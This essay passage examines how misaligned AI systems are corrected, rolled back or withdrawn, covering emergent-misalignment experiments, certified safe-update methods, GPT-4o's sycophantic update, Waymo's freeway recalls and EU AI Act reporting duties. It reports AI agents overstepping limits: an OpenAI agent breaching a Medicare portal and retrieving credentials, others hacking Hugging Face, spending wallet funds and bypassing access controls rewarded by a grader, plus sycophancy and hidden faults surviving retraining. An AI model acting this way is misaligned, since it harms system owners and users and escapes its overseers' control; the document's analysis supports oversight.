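Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether some of the evidence is about safety at all. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. Taken at face value, the safe training had made the model immune to relapse, as developers would want.

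The immunity came from a flaw in the data. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the corrected model could become misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and its correction depend heavily on superficial features of the training examples.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives a narrower reading of what appears to be the same experiment. It argues that matching the lengths removed the apparent immunity but not the misalignment, and that the mismatch was in the safe answers written for that experiment, not in the data of earlier studies. This seems right. If so, OpenAI's finding of a quick correction still holds, but there is no good evidence that a quick correction protects a model against the same bad data later.

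Repeated corrections may become less effective. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods for restoring safety to two open models that attacks had made unsafe. Most restored it only in part. The most effective method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, also made one of the models less useful. When one model had resisted the original attack, some of the methods made it less safe. Over several rounds of attack and correction, the models became less useful, and both the attacks and the corrections became less effective.

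### A region in which updates stay safe

None of these experiments guarantees that a corrected model stays corrected. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) proves such a guarantee for small reinforcement learning policies by limiting the parameter values that later updates can reach.

The designer marks every action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The algorithm then builds a box around the current parameters, with a separate range for each one. It makes the box as large as it can while proving that every policy inside still prefers a safe action in every state that has a marked action. When the policy later learns a new task, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

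The proof uses the fact that if the safe actions have a high enough total probability, the most likely action must be safe. Suppose a state has two safe actions and one unsafe action, and the safe ones together have a probability above two thirds. Then the more likely safe action has a probability above one third and the unsafe action has a probability below one third, so a policy that always takes its most likely action takes a safe one. With at most $M$ safe actions in any of these states, the threshold for the total is $M/(M+1)$. The algorithm checks this threshold for the whole box at once by computing upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs.

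In one test, a policy learned to cross a frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares without falling into a hole, and then had to learn to cross a second lake with holes in different places. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Limit on the second round of training | No fall on the first lake | Reached the goal on the first lake | Reached the goal on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 100% |
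| Penalty for changing important parameters | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Certified box | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The penalty is a common way to reduce forgetting, but a strong enough reward can outweigh it. The box is a hard limit. On the largest lake tested, which had 8 by 8 squares, the certified policy did slightly worse on the second layout than policies without the limit.

A language model is far more complex than an environment with 64 squares. The method has to list every state in which an action could be unsafe, and nobody can list every conversation in which an answer could do harm. It also assumes that the policy always takes its most likely action, but language models usually pick at random among several likely tokens. The guarantee covers only the old task, so the policy may still be unsafe on the new one.

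Anisimov and colleagues' method also needs a safe start. If the first policy is unsafe, no box around it can pass the test, and the algorithm returns nothing. The method can therefore preserve a correction that someone has already made, provided the corrected policy is safe in every listed state.

### Is correction cheap, or does it hide the fault?

The evidence can be read as showing that correcting a model takes little effort once someone knows what is wrong with it, or that correction mostly removes the faults that tests detect and leaves hidden ones behind.

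The view that a little retraining can make an unsafe model safe rests on OpenAI's 35 updates and on the ten faults that Chen and colleagues reduced. Work on the models' internals also supports it. Wang and colleagues found features inside GPT-4o, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable themes. One of these, which they call the toxic persona, controlled much of the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted single features in misaligned versions of four open models and brought their rates of misalignment nearly back to those of the original models. If a fault works through a few existing features, that would help explain why a small change can reverse it.

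*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) adds that this kind of fault may be less common than it seemed. Only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and the fault appeared late in fine-tuning, when the model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping earlier prevented it and kept 93% of task performance on average. However, larger models were more susceptible, so the low count may not apply to the largest ones.

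The main evidence for hidden faults comes from Anthropic's agent tests, the formatting instruction and the sleeper agents. The implanted beliefs that passed their tests but failed in later training are further evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such faults could add up. Automated research might produce convincing evidence of safety that contains systematic errors, which neither people nor AI reviewers notice, and developers would then trust a model they should not. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by using fixed tests instead of anyone's judgment, but somebody still has to choose the tests, and there is no test for a fault that nobody has noticed.

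The evidence that a little retraining can correct a model comes mostly from small models or from faults that researchers had recently introduced. The evidence that faults can stay hidden after retraining comes from researchers who knew the bad training data and could therefore choose a cue that triggered the fault. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would supply such a cue. The final rate of 0.41% in the GPT-4o experiment could mean either that the correction removed nearly all of the fault or that the standard questions missed most of what was left.

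The two readings mostly describe different faults. Correction has been easy where the tests covered the situations in which the fault appeared, but Anthropic's result shows that much of a fault can remain when the training doesn't cover those situations. For an operator, finding out where the model misbehaves is therefore harder than retraining it. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a developer who doesn't know the bad data could guess the cues, and searching through all possible prompts is impractical.

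Looking inside the model may help with that search. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on their main test of misalignment. But they identified the feature using a fault they already knew about, and a new kind of fault might work through features that nobody is monitoring.

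## Withdrawing a deployed system or correcting it in use

Most systems have an off switch, so an operator who suspects a fault can act before finding every situation that triggers it. This seems to remove the problem of an unsafe start. A company that can disconnect its chatbot seems to have a safe policy already, as did the engineer who could always leave the self-parking car in the street.

### The argument from the off switch

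The argument has four steps.

1. The operator can stop the system at any time.
2. A stopped system takes no actions, so it can't break a constraint.
3. Stopping is therefore a feasible policy that the operator always has.
4. An operator who keeps an unsafe system running while correcting it has passed over a safe alternative, so the unsafe start is a choice.

If this is right, the methods that assume a safe start are enough. The operator could stop the system, correct it offline and return it to service gradually. Stopping would remain the backup, much like the conservative prior policy that Wendl and colleagues use. An operator who instead corrected the system in use would be choosing to let other people bear any harm that resulted.

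The argument is hard to fault when nobody relies on the system yet. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that in late September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and two days later delayed the release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorized behavior. The delay had a downside, but no one lost a service they already had.

The second step fails for a moving vehicle. Suppose a driverless car on a freeway switches off and brakes to a halt in its lane. A driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 meters to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 100 meters away, the driver hits it at about 56 km/h. The car is safe once parked, but it needs a working policy to leave the freeway and park. An operator can immediately stop sending cars onto the freeway but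 has to let the ones already there drive off it.

The second step also fails if people come to harm without the service. Suppose a telephone assistant that advises patients gives dangerous advice to 2 callers in 1,000, but if it were turned off, 5 in 1,000 would come to harm waiting for a nurse. Stopping it would more than double the harm. The operator did choose this unsafe start, but made that choice at launch, by letting callers depend on the assistant without keeping nurses on standby. By the time the fault appears, the operator may have no good choice left.

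The first step, withdrawing the system, is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. A commentator at the Marketing AI Institute said of a faulty OpenAI update, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The provider can stop offering the file, warn users and publish a corrected version, but every old copy keeps working. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 95% of them replace it. The 5,000 remaining copies probably include those whose owners want the unsafe behavior. The provider's last chance to prevent all use of the model is before release, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety for releasing weights than for offering the same model online.

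The fourth step relies on the unstated assumption that the operator knows the system is unsafe. Operators don't choose between stopping and continuing until they know about the fault.

### Controls between full service and shutdown

An operator can also limit a system without stopping it. The table gives rough times for a system that the provider runs itself.

| Control | How soon it acts | Harm that continues | What the operator needs beforehand |
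|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | minutes if it exists, days if someone has to build it | harmful outputs that the filter misses | a filter on every output and examples of the fault |
| Reduced permissions | minutes | harm through text and through actions still allowed | permission checks that run outside the model |
| Earlier version | hours to a day | the whole fault until the switch, then any older faults | a stored version that lacks the fault and still works with current tools |
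| Retraining | days to months | the whole fault until the new version is ready | tests that reveal the fault, and suitable training data |
| Withdrawal | minutes for a chatbot, the length of a ride for a taxi | harm to people who relied on the service, and harm from copies elsewhere | a safe way to stop and a substitute for users |

An operator can reduce a system's permissions without understanding the fault. If an agent has been making unauthorized payments, the operator can cut off its access to accounts before anyone knows why. Filtering requires more knowledge, because someone has to describe the outputs to block. Retraining requires the most, because although the training can be quick, the operator then has to find out whether the fault persists outside the tests.

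Because the quick controls often prevent only part of the harm, operators do best to combine them. If a fault harms 1,000 people a day and retraining takes ten days, retraining alone leaves 10,000 people harmed. A filter that starts after two hours and prevents 60% of the harm reduces that to about 4,050. If the operator also returns to an earlier version after 24 hours, the number falls to about 450, and it no longer depends on how long retraining takes. Shutting the service down after one hour would keep the number to about 42, but every user would lose the service.

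In practice, an earlier version of the system is the closest substitute for the known safe policy that the theorems assume, but as with that policy, a safe one may not exist. If a fault has been present from the first day, like the distance sensor's error of reading half a meter too long, every stored version may contain it.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

An update made GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT service, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI already had a sound earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates.

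| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts to roll out the update. |
| Friday, April 25 | The update reaches all users. |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model's behavior is unacceptable. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
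| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its analysis of the causes. |

The update was thus fully deployed for about three days before the rollback began and four before it ended. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI says the new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, and the company spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable. Users had a working chatbot throughout, and OpenAI could remove the faulty version before making further changes to the training.

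OpenAI could also have avoided the episode by keeping the old version. Some of its expert testers had found the new model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because it partly measured user approval, which the model had been partly trained to win. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when such trials go well, which makes the old version the default until there is good evidence for the new one.

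### Waymo, November 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, withdrew only part of its service after its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The dates below come from ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) and from the federal recall notice as described in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

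| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 18 | Incidents of a similar kind occur in California. |
| October 1 to November 6 | At least eight incidents occur in which Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes. |
| November 6 | A Waymo car tries to get past highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic. The same day, Waymo updates its software to keep cars away from closed lanes. |
| A few days later | Three more cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
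| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo pauses freeway rides in every market. |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls. |

The accounts disagree on timing, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles dates an incident with three cars in a construction zone to November 5, before the update. Either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong. If three cars did enter closed lanes after the update, the update had not removed the fault, though it might have made it rarer. At the earlier rate, about one incident would occur in five days, and three in such a short time could be bad luck or the result of a single badly marked closure.

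Waymo's pause of its US freeway operations affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it was the company's second freeway halt of the year. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect data on closed lanes while a person can still prevent a violation. In California, the ban also covers driverless testing.

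Waymo issued two software recalls on the same day, one for a problem with closed lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles. According to The Machine Record, Waymo had already distributed an update for the hand-signal problem but was still developing one for closed lanes.

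This explains why Waymo could reasonably keep its city service. The fault without a fix occurs on freeways, so keeping the cars off freeways contains it. The police-signal fault can also occur on city streets, but Waymo had a correction in place for it. Keeping the city service was reasonable provided that correction works better than the closed-lane update of November 6.

Stopping the city service might also have caused more injuries than it prevented. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The cars were still giving over half a million city rides a week in mid-November. If all those riders switched to cars with average human drivers, there would be about 100 injury crashes for every 18 with Waymo.

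That record is a weaker argument for keeping the freeway service because it averages over all kinds of driving. A car can be safer than a human driver overall but more dangerous to the crew in a closed lane. Waymo says that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the recent construction-zone incidents, but that does not show how likely the next incident was to kill a worker. The pause therefore addresses a risk that the injury figures are too coarse to measure.

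### The Medicare portal, June 2026

When an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, OpenAI could have shut the agent down with almost no disruption. The agent ran on an internal model that was not meant for release, so no customer depended on it. But OpenAI did not learn of the breach until long after it was over.

The agent's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figures and then took unauthorized actions. It entered the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. It did not access individual patients' records.

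Documents presented to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes, show how long each later step took.

| Step | Dates, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | up to 54 |
| From that record to an email to the agency | August 12 to September 10 | at least 29 |
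| From the email to confirmation of the flaw | September 10 to 15 | 5 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinators heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

By then the agent had been finished for months, so stopping it would have prevented nothing. But the delay did a different harm, because the agency couldn't repair a flaw it didn't know about. The agent had found that anyone could run commands on the server without a password. This flaw would have existed without OpenAI, but only OpenAI was in a position to report it in June. If an attacker had a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw on any given day, the chance over the 88 days from the breach to its confirmation would be 8.4%. If OpenAI had noticed the breach and sent its email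 the same day, the chance would have been 0.5%.

A notice can also be wrong. The September 10 email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, while its later statement said the model had retrieved some. Anyone who relied on the email had less reason to change those credentials right away.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incidents, because it lacked monitoring. OpenAI started searching its records of billions of past runs only after its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face, an incident that became public in July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June and came to light months later. In one case, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission on June 26, and OpenAI found out in September.

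Late detection during training can also make a model worse, because each week without detection could add to the behavior that someone later has to train away. In another case, an agent got around access controls to download 24 years of hospital data, and the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. This is the reward for undetected violations that Baum describes. Forlini reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio names such rewards as a possible cause of the Hugging Face attack.

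OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Six days after its email to Australia, it announced a voluntary process for disclosing such cases (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" and that the company would support mandatory reporting (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*).

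### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall aims to get it back from existing ones or disable it. Article 20 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a safety component of a machine. A provider with reason to believe that such a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell the businesses that distribute or use it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

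These duties will apply to providers from December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start to these dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models started earlier. Article 55 requires providers of such models released since August 2, 2025 to report serious incidents and possible corrections without undue delay. Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 has also allowed the European Commission to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider could stop distributing a model's weights but could not enforce a recall of copies that people have already downloaded.

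A 15-day limit would have cut the second delay in the Medicare case roughly in half. It would not have shortened the first, longer delay, because the limit begins when the provider learns of the incident. Article 72 addresses that first delay by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An unreleased model working on the live internet could arguably fall under either the exemption or the exception.

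Waymo's recalls fall under US federal vehicle safety law, which requires a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, notify the owners and fix it for free. The report can come before the fix, so Waymo could file a recall for closed lanes without having one. A recall doesn't by itself take a vehicle off the road. California took Waymo's vehicles off its freeways by restricting the company's state permit, and ABC News reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows the state that its corrections work.
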